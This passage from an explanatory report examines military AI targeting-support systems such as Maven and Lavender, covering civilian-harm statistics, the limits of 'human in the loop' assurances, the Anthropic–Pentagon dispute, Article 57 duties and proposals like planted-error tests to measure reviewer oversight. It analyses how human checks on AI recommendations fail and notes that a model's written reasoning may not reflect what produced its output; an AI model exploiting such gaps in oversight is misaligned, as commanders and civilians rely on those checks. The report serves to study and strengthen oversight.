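Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 deaths per strike. At that rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is less certain. Only about nine of the 64 strikes before Maven, or one in seven, were harmful, so a change of this size could easily be chance.

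It is unclear whether Maven caused any of this. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the requirement that strikes there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike without any AI. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi concedes that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role. The figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia noticeably safer, since a large improvement should have been visible unless the looser rules cancelled it out.

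Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the US military has confirmed five. A study's conclusions could therefore depend heavily on which count it used.

### Who holds the missing data

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, and that it matters less whether a person or a machine gave it. He told O'Connor that a military can't say whether its tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the results of operations that involve AI. His point weakens both Palantir's assurance about protecting civilians and the claim that AI has increased the killing.

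One death in Iraq suggests that the US military is far from being able to check whether AI contributed to a strike that killed a civilian. On the night of 2 February 2024, it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. Central Command's chief technology officer said later that month that Maven had helped identify targets for the attacks. The military acknowledged killing al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the officer had described.

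The command also said it had found no errors in the vetting or the estimate of civilian harm, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). That may be correct, because al-Rawi could have been a bystander at a properly chosen target. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told the newspaper that the answer implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. The records might equally exist but not mention AI. Airwars found that none of the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments it has reviewed examined the technology behind the choice of target.

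To settle the question, someone would have to put several kinds of record together:

| Data | What they would show | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Which strikes used AI, and at what stage | Whether AI-assisted strikes differ from others | Regional commands, if they recorded it |
| Every recommendation that reviewers rejected, and why | Whether review removes errors or good targets | Commands and Palantir for Maven, the Israeli military for Lavender and Gospel |
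| A later check of a random sample of targets | The real error rate, including mistakes nobody complained about | Commands and intelligence agencies |
| Civilian deaths for each strike | Total harm, and harm per strike | Commands, monitors such as Airwars, and local authorities |
| Test results for false labels and missed objects, by terrain | Whether the software or the analyst is better at a given task | The Pentagon's Maven office and the units that tested it |
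| Targets that staff chose without AI under the same rules | The baseline that every claim about improvement needs | Commands |

A random sample of strikes may be the most valuable evidence and the least likely to exist. Militaries usually investigate a strike after someone reports civilian deaths, so a man killed because he was mistaken for a fighter may never be counted if nobody reports that he was a civilian. Comparing AI-assisted strikes with those chosen without AI is also becoming harder, because few American targeting teams still work without Maven.

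Public information is shrinking as well. U.S. Africa Command used to publish quarterly reports on civilian harm. It stopped sharing casualty estimates and harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Commands should at least be able to record their use of AI. The agency that runs Maven's image analysis already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and a command could copy that notice into the file for each strike.

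## Law, responsibility and the assurance that a human decides

US Central Command couldn't tell reporters whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. But its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video released on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) quotes him telling a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop".

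According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper said immediately afterward in the video that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He didn't name the tools. By then, US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets.

### What the assurance is worth

An army that assures people a human decides keeps its software out of the debate over autonomous weapons and makes clear that its officers are still responsible for each attack. Its suppliers can say that the army's officers, not their product, make the lethal decisions. The public hears that someone with a conscience looked at the target before the attack.

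Villar thinks the last effect is the main purpose. Armed forces need the public to believe they take due care to spare civilians, and in her view they adopt decision support because a human signature creates that belief. She offers little evidence of this motive, and militaries mostly praise these systems for their speed, which is reason enough to buy them. But the signature can reassure the public whether or not anyone intended it to.

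The assurance is meaningful because it rules out a weapon that picks its own target, and it goes further than US policy requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a human in the loop. A commander can meet the requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Cooper was therefore describing a practice that the Pentagon could abandon without breaking its own directive.

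His statement can also be true and still mislead. It would be true of Reviewer A in the earlier example, who approves all 1,000 recommendations and stops none of the 100 wrong ones. Most people who hear that a human makes the final decision will probably assume that the human examined the target, and Cooper gave no information about that. He may not have meant to deceive anyone. A short wartime video is a poor place to explain review procedures, and some of the details could help an enemy, though it's harder to see how the average time officers spent on a target would.

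### A line drawn at fully autonomous weapons

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much this line permits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

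Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government.

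*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". Amodei thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's models are not reliable enough to power them and that such weapons can't be trusted to show the critical judgement of trained troops. He supported partially autonomous weapons and listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude.

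If Claude ranks 1,000 targets and an officer approves each one within seconds, a person is still in the loop, so this doesn't cross Anthropic's line. But Amodei's reasons for the line apply almost as strongly here. The model may make the same mistakes when it ranks targets as when it controls a weapon, and an officer with no time to think adds very little critical judgement.

Anthropic could answer that even a hurried approval gives someone a chance to stop a mistake, and that a software company is badly placed to police how a headquarters works. The California court found that the company could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Even the limit the company did set depended on the Pentagon keeping to the contract.

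The Pentagon's supporters see the case as a question of who sets the limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The argument is serious because elected officials and courts normally decide how a democracy may fight, and commanders can't base plans on a tool that its maker might restrict. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and would help the military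 move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic. According to the company's brief, it had to challenge them in separate courts because the government made them under different statutes (Anthropic, 2026). On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic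 a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it.

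The military has meanwhile been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) described the plan in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The international law scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that Maven now incorporates xAI's model Grok. They cite reports that Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that forces attacked within 96 hours early in recent operations. Changing the model does not give reviewers more time or better evidence. Neither court had to consider whether an officer's approval was a real check.

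### What Article 57 requires

The law of war's main rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and to refrain from attacks that they expect to cause excessive harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. An officer who sees one nominated target at a time can't make that comparison, so someone earlier in the targeting cycle has to make it.

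Several people can be involved in planning and deciding, so the duty doesn't fall only on whoever signs last. Switzerland accepted these obligations only for officers at battalion level and above until it dropped the restriction in 2005.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did neither, so the treaty binds none of the three. But customary international law, which binds every state, contains the same core duties to verify targets and avoid excessive harm. Woodcock and Dorsey cite the Pentagon's law of war manual alongside Article 57. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court held that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activities before attacking them for taking part in hostilities.

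The word "feasible" limits the duty. Many states declared when they joined the treaty that it means practicable in the circumstances at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The duty does not require certainty. The time available for checks may range from seconds for a crew facing an incoming missile to weeks for staff planning the opening of a war.

Technology can also make the duty more demanding. If software can compare every building on a target list with a recent satellite image in an afternoon, that check becomes feasible. A military that has the software but doesn't use it has a weaker excuse for skipping the check than one without it.

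### How courts judge a commander

Courts assess these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The tribunal was dealing with proportionality, but lawyers apply much the same standard to verification.

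This protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, because an honest and reasonable mistake about a target doesn't break the rule. But it doesn't excuse commanders who leave available information unread. Woodcock and Dorsey therefore ask what a commander knew or should have known.

They argue that the commanders responsible for Minab should have known of the risk because analysts had raised doubts about the site. That inference is weak, since the analyst's note never reached the commanders. The database warnings that the commanders reportedly bypassed are better evidence that they should have known.

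Woodcock and Dorsey also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. He alleged that target records had gone years without review despite a rule requiring one every three to five years, and that the agency's leaders considered this acceptable. This is one insider's account, but if it is accurate, it implicates those leaders more than the officer who approved the strike.

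Speed could also change the standard. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if every headquarters approves hundreds of targets a day, courts may come to see that pace as normal and excuse the mistakes that follow from it. A court could resist this by asking why the commander had so little time. A staff that plans to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war sets its own deadline, unlike a ship's crew under attack. There can be good military reasons for such a plan, but they justify rushing decisions about missile launchers much more than decisions about buildings.

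### Why an estimate of deaths is not a judgement

Software can estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, but the rule of proportionality also requires deciding whether those deaths would be excessive.

Suppose an attack is estimated to kill eight civilians. If the target is a launcher about to fire on a crowded town, many commanders would attack, and a court might well find this reasonable. If the target is a junior fighter asleep at home, the same eight deaths are much harder to justify. The estimate is the same in both cases, and because lives and military advantage have no common unit, someone has to judge how to weigh one against the other.

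The estimate can also hide the uncertainty that the commander most needs to know about. An average of eight might mean that about eight people are almost certainly in the building, or that there is a 90 percent chance the building is empty and a 10 percent chance that 80 people are sheltering in the basement. In the second case, the sensible response is to find out whether anyone is there.

Any estimate of civilian deaths also depends on what the target is. If the records label a school as a barracks, an estimate based on them may count the people inside as fighters and put expected civilian deaths close to zero. An attack on a school that has no military use is unlawful however low the estimate is.

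Commanders sometimes set numerical limits in advance. Under the US threshold, a strike with high expected harm goes to a more senior official for a further judgement. Israeli officers described an allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter, which would replace judgement if officers treated any strike below the limit as acceptable. Commanders differ widely in how they weigh civilian lives, so a firm ceiling can restrain the most permissive of them, but a strike below the ceiling can still be excessive.

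A language model could go beyond estimating the harm and write a reasoned opinion on whether that harm is excessive. An officer might find the opinion useful, as they might a lawyer's memo, but the people who plan or approve the attack would still have the duty to decide.

### Whether unexamined approval breaks the law

Lawyers disagree about whether an officer who approves a recommendation without examining it has met the law's requirements. Villar holds that authorisation alone is not the legal assessment the law requires. In one of her examples, a civilian who takes up arms loses protection from attack only while taking part in the fighting. A profile built from past behaviour can't establish what that person is doing now. Woodcock and Dorsey reach a similar conclusion from the duty to verify. That duty assumes a real opportunity to check and challenge information before an attack, and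 they argue that fast AI-assisted work erodes this opportunity.

The opposing argument is that the law requires only "feasible" precautions. Commanders have long relied on radar, informants and other people's reports, and the law has never required them to verify everything in person. If tests show that a system makes fewer mistakes than analysts do, using it may be a feasible precaution. On this view, the approver also remains fully responsible, because nobody can transfer a legal duty to software.

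Both sides can accept that the final officer need not repeat checks that others have done properly, but they disagree about whether a system's test record can replace a check of the particular target. The wording of Article 57 favours a separate check, because it requires people to verify the objectives they are about to attack. The protocol also requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, although it sets no percentage threshold for doubt.

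In many cases, the answer depends on which further checks were possible. When a radar operator has seconds before impact, a tested system may be the only verification available. But the army could probably have spared enough officers to spend ten minutes checking each name on Lavender's list. If that check had a fair chance of showing that someone else now had the phone, it is hard to see how approving the names after 20 seconds was doing everything feasible.

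The two governments have also not relied on the permissive reading in public. Israel's account of its directives and Cooper's assurance are claims that review takes place, not arguments that it is unnecessary. If the Israeli officers' account of their checks is correct, Israel would need a different legal defence from the one it has given.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Holding the approver fully responsible can be unfair, even if it is legally tidy. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation that built it.

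One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but much of the public discussion treated the crash as their failure alone.

An officer who approves targets based on a summary is in a similar position. After a wrongful strike, the file contains that officer's approval but perhaps no record of who chose the cut-off or decided how many reviewers to employ. The first official explanation for Minab, "human error in wartime", had some of the same effect because it drew attention to unnamed analysts and away from the systems they used.

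Other writers worry that nobody will take the blame, because each person involved has a partial excuse. The approver trusted the folder, the analyst trusted the software, the developers had warned of its limits, and the commander followed procedure. Woodcock and Dorsey add that as exchanges between people and machines grow more complicated, it becomes harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it.

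Both outcomes can follow from the same strike, even without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake didn't contain the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues in Europe, but the strike went ahead. The CIA later dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six others. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also found that, because another agency had misinformed senior leaders, it would be inappropriate to hold them criminally responsible.

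The best reply to both worries is that responsibility should lie with the people who have control. Commanders who choose the cut-off, the pace and the number of reviewers know, or can find out, how many mistakes their choices will produce, while an approver who sees one file at a time may have no idea.

| Person | What they control | What would make them answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Whether a particular strike goes ahead | Ignoring a warning, or a check they had time to make |
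| Commander who sets the procedure | Cut-offs, pace and number of reviewers | Carrying on although they knew reviewers couldn't check targets |
| Head of the agency that keeps the records | How often staff renew them | Leaving records out of date despite repeated warnings |
| Official who approves the system | Which tests it must pass and where forces may use it | Approving it for a task or place that nobody had tested |
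| Supplier | The display and the account of the system's limits | Concealing known faults |

This doesn't let a negligent approver off, and nobody's responsibility shrinks because several people share it.

Criminal law fits this scheme badly. Commanders can be guilty of crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing, but an approver who honestly believed that a school was a barracks may not have committed a crime. A prosecutor could instead accuse the commander directly of launching attacks with reckless disregard for civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge. Choosing a pace that is certain to produce some mistakes, without knowing which targets will be wrong, is more than recklessness but does not clearly amount to intent or knowledge.

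A military can discipline or dismiss the people who set its procedures without prosecuting them. A state can also be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual committed a crime, and it can pay compensation without first deciding who was to blame. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay China $28 million for the building. It has not yet formally accepted responsibility for the Minab strike.

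## Ways to make human review substantive

The people who set the pace and staffing of target review can also improve it. Most proposals for doing so come from medicine and other civilian fields, so much of the evidence is indirect. Each of the eight measures below addresses a different weakness.

| Measure | Weakness it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer records a judgement before seeing the software's | Overtrust in the machine | Extra time, and users dislike it |
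| Software asks questions instead of giving answers | Agreement without thought | Time and annoyance |
| File shows the source and age of each claim | Old or weak evidence that looks solid | Staff to keep records linked and current |
| Testers plant known errors | Nobody knows how many errors reviewers catch | Reviewing time, and the danger that a false target escapes |
| Minimum review times or caps on targets | Haste | More reviewers or fewer strikes |
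| Training | Ignorance of how the software fails | Time away from duty |
| Independent checks of results | Mistakes that nobody reports | Analysts with access to secret files |
| A second AI checks the first | More material than people can examine | False alarms and false reassurance |

### Changing what the reviewer sees

A reviewer could study images of a building and write down what it appears to be before seeing the software's label. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which researchers delayed the machine's explanation, showed it only on request, or withheld it until the person had decided. These changes can reduce over-reliance, but people liked the most effective ones least.

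Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments always answered first, and most still reversed their answer when the robot disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first but rarely changed their answers to match wrong advice, perhaps because they could check the aircraft against a guide. The measure probably works best when reviewers can recheck the evidence, and it would do little for an officer who has only a name and a score.

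An officer who receives only files on buildings that the software has nominated as targets knows its assessment before opening them. A unit could add files on buildings that the software did not nominate, so that officers could not infer the assessment from receiving a file. If half the files were of this kind, the workload would double.

Software can also prompt people to re-examine a decision. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second program that looks for the weakest evidence behind a decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the result. The paper gives the example of a 40-year-old man with chronic back pain. Software put his likely benefit from surgery at 28 percent, and the surgeon sent him to a pain programme, which didn't relieve the pain. A physiotherapist there suspected a narrowed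 spinal canal, a scan confirmed it, and surgery relieved his symptoms. A reflection machine might have flagged the possibility of a narrowed canal at the start. For the building in Minab, it might have prompted reviewers to check when the site was last photographed.

The evidence for framing AI explanations as questions is promising but thin. Fischer cites one experiment in which this improved people's judgement. Ordinary explanations failed to help doctors recognise wrong treatment advice in one study, and in another they made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. These two results need not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people gain more from AI that gives explanations. When a machine is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice more often will raise their average score but also let more of its mistakes through.

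A design's popularity with users is a poor guide to whether it works. Physicians liked a system that set out the evidence for and against a decision, but it didn't make them more accurate. Haselager and colleagues accept that questioning a recommendation takes time and effort, and their prototype for back pain was still hypothetical when they wrote. An officer with 86 seconds per target has no time to answer such questions, and one who sees the same question with every file will soon click past it.

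A simpler change is to show the source and date of every claim. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship might have stopped sooner if the report had stated that a chatbot produced its main finding. But the databases behind the Minab strike carried warnings, and commanders reportedly bypassed them. A stronger measure would be for the software to block the file, for instance when a building's latest image is over 30 days old, unless a named officer records a reason.

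EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) supports the same principle for civilian systems, recommending that they halt or change course when conditions exceed what they can handle. Such a block would have delayed strikes on many sites on the first day of the war with Iran. Commanders would need to be able to override it for missile launchers, and someone would have to monitor how often they did. Central Command has tightened its rules on refreshing targets since Minab, but staff under pressure can skip a rule more easily than a software block.

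### Planting known errors

A military could measure how many wrong targets reviewers catch by slipping files it knows to be wrong in among the ones they normally receive. The changes above don't measure this. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The mammography study that EDPS describes used the same idea, with 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, some of which came with wrong AI suggestions.

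Suppose testers plant 50 errors and reviewers catch 10. The estimated detection rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent. Because 50 is a small number, luck could have moved the result a good deal. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.2, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. This gives a detection rate of 0.221 ± 0.109, or roughly 11 to 33 percent. If the software's next 1,000 nominations contained 100 real errors, reviewers would miss about 80 of them, and plausibly anywhere from 67 to 89. Planting 200 errors and catching 40 would narrow the range for the detection rate to 15 to 26 percent.

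Testers also need to know how often the same reviewers reject correct targets. If that rate is 20 percent too, the reviewers are no better than Reviewer C, who rejects files at random.

The test can also give a rough count of real errors. Suppose the reviewers catch six real errors in the same batch. If they catch 20 percent of all errors, the batch probably contained about 30, and they missed 24. The total would be about 18 if they catch 33 percent, and about 54 if they catch 11 percent.

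Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, although these tests assume they are equally hard. Whoever makes them must be certain they are wrong, which favours blatant cases such as a hospital labelled as a barracks. An invented file may also have visible flaws, such as a date in the wrong format, and reviewers who hear that a test is under way will look harder. Real errors have often survived earlier checks because all the records agree.

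Planted errors can be harder to spot than real ones if the tester removes every clue. Real mistakes often come with clues, such as an analyst's doubts or a colleague's knowledge of the town. A reviewer can also phone someone to ask about a real building, which isn't possible if the tester invented it.

Past mistakes are probably the best material for testing reviewers. A tester could take the pre-strike file on the Minab school, disguise the location, and count how many officers reject it. The test files should go to many reviewers, because dividing 50 errors among three people would test those three and not the whole staff.

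Fifty files at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours to review. A more serious risk is that a planted target reaches a crew, so the software would have to block the target's coordinates from being sent to any weapon. Planting errors regularly may also keep reviewers alert, since people seem to catch more mistakes when a machine's accuracy varies. In that case, the measured rate would hold only while the programme continued.

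### Time, training and further checks

A minimum review time of ten minutes would limit one reviewer to 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, so 1,000 targets a day would require 21 reviewers, or 42 if two people checked each target. But a reviewer could easily satisfy the rule by leaving a file open without reading it. A daily cap on targets per reviewer is harder to evade, because a commander who wants more strikes has to find more reviewers. Either rule needs an exception for forces under attack, and a loosely worded exception could cover most strikes.

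Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. Four ten-minute reviews per target would take about 670 hours for 1,000 targets, and each reviewer could assume that the other three were thorough. One thorough check by one named person might well catch more. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that involves these systems, which would fit well with a single check.

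The evidence for training is mixed. The two aircraft experiments suggest that training or knowledge of AI may help, but neither assigned people to training at random. A lecture on automation bias could backfire, as warnings about a machine's errors did in another experiment. Practice with feedback seems more promising. Reviewers could review practice cases with planted errors and then learn which ones they missed.

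Poor training can also leave people unable to override a machine they distrust. EDPS cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down and inadequately trained pilots struggled to override it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that analysts who keep deferring to software may lose the ability to do the work themselves. Regular practice without the software would guard against this, but it would take up some of the time the software saves.

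Independent checks after strikes can find errors that every reviewer missed. A separate team could reinvestigate a random sample of targets, including those that nobody complained about. If five out of 100 were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 2 and 11 percent. The findings would come too late for the people already killed, but the command could raise the cut-off or stop using the system for that kind of target.

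An inspection team would need access and the power to act. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to alter the algorithm. An inspection team that reports only to the commander whose strikes it examines could be similarly powerless.

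A second AI system could check the first faster than any human staff could. Suppose 100 of the first system's target nominations are wrong. A second system that catches 80 percent of errors would miss 20. But if half of the errors come from an outdated database that both systems rely on, the second would miss all 50 of those. It would catch 40 of the other 50, so 60 would get through.

If the second system also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 correct nominations, reviewers will have 85 flagged files to examine closely, few enough to give each one far more time. But they may relax too much about the other 915, which contain the 60 remaining errors. The second system would be more useful with different data and a different task, such as searching recent images and public maps for signs of a school.

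### Control before the final approval

All these measures assume that the final approval is worth improving, but Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person at the end of the process provides only the appearance of meaningful control. She also argues that focusing on this person distracts from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. She describes "life-cycle" models, which spread control across a system's development, testing, use and later evaluation.

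On this view, a military should put most of its effort into designing the system, testing it, setting the rules of engagement, and deciding where commanders may use it. These decisions affect far more people than any single approval does. In the earlier example of bombed houses in Gaza, an enforced limit on civilian deaths would have saved far more people than a perfect identity check. Designers and testers also work in peacetime, when they can take months over a question that an approving officer must settle in minutes.

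The best argument for reviewing individual targets is that earlier controls, such as testing and commanders' rules, don't cover the facts of each case. Testing may show that a system mislabels 2 percent of buildings, but not which ones. If a family moves into an empty warehouse in March, after commanders wrote their rules in January, somebody has to look at the warehouse to find out. Senior commanders can also loosen the earlier controls when they want more strikes, as Israeli commanders reportedly did with their limits on civilian deaths.

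Final review can protect a family in a warehouse only if the reviewer can see that they are there. Without recent images, the reviewer knows no more about the warehouse than whoever wrote the targeting rule. Rules and final review therefore depend on each other, and reviewers' results on planted errors could inform the rules. If reviewers catch 70 percent of planted errors about vehicles but only 15 percent of those about people, a commander could let the software nominate vehicles but not people.

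### What existing rules cover

The law of war applies to any attack, however a military chose the target. Few rules written specifically for military AI reach decision support.

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover AI-DSS. An update was due by early September 2026, but changing only the definitions of autonomy would still leave out software that nominates targets for people to approve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover this software and to require readable logs of how each system reached its output and a legal review, in addition to the duties already described. The logs would help investigators, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

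The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a civilian regulator, advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to supervise the system accordingly. One of its examples is a police force in Durham, England, where officers formally decided whether to charge suspects but frequently followed an algorithm's risk rating. The Pentagon could adopt a similar presumption and hold a targeting system to the standards for autonomous weapons if reviewers caught almost none of the errors planted to test them. A command could avoid the presumption by never running the test, so the Pentagon would have to make testing compulsory.

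In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, though testing a model doesn't test the people who approve its output. A Senate panel then approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, urged lawmakers to put robust safeguards into the act for 2027.

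The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still a bill in the text dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Those standards would not change how an officer reviews a list of targets. To change that, Congress would have to set requirements for the software that compiles the list and the people who approve it.

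A US-led political declaration of November 2023, endorsed by more than 50 states, is the international text that most clearly covers AI decision support systems. It includes decision support among military AI capabilities and calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias, but it isn't legally binding. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight but exempts military systems.

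States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unclear how far this duty extends to decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the duty applies to software that forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

The UN talks in Geneva cover autonomous weapons, so they exclude AI-DSS. They ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a rule that requires consensus among the 128 member states. A group of experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether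 it should be binding. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to Russia's opposition.

Many states support rules on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records more support for a General Assembly resolution. But a treaty that banned fully autonomous weapons without defining human control could encourage militaries to add nominal human approval to stay within the law.

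Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for bringing AI-DSS into international policy.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI-DSS to the talks on autonomous weapons | Diplomats can use a decade of expertise on human control | The talks would cover only a few AI-DSS or become too broad |
| Start a separate process | It could draw on AI rules in health care and policing | It would take time and might contradict the rules for weapons |
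| Take no specific approach | States stay flexible and can discuss military AI as a whole | The results would probably be too general to reduce particular risks |

They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. The November outcome weakens the case for adding AI-DSS to the weapons talks, because any state that opposes binding rules could also block them for decision support. States could choose different voting rules in a separate process, but if the main military powers refused to join, the resulting rules would not bind the armies that use these systems most.

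Recent UN efforts come closest to the option of taking no specific approach. The UN's disarmament research institute planned to open a forum on military AI on 22 October 2026, and it is writing guidelines for the companies that build such systems. Its director, Robin Geiss, argued that companies' design decisions determine whether these systems are reliable and can operate lawfully. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), he was vague about what the forum would do, and the guidelines will be voluntary.
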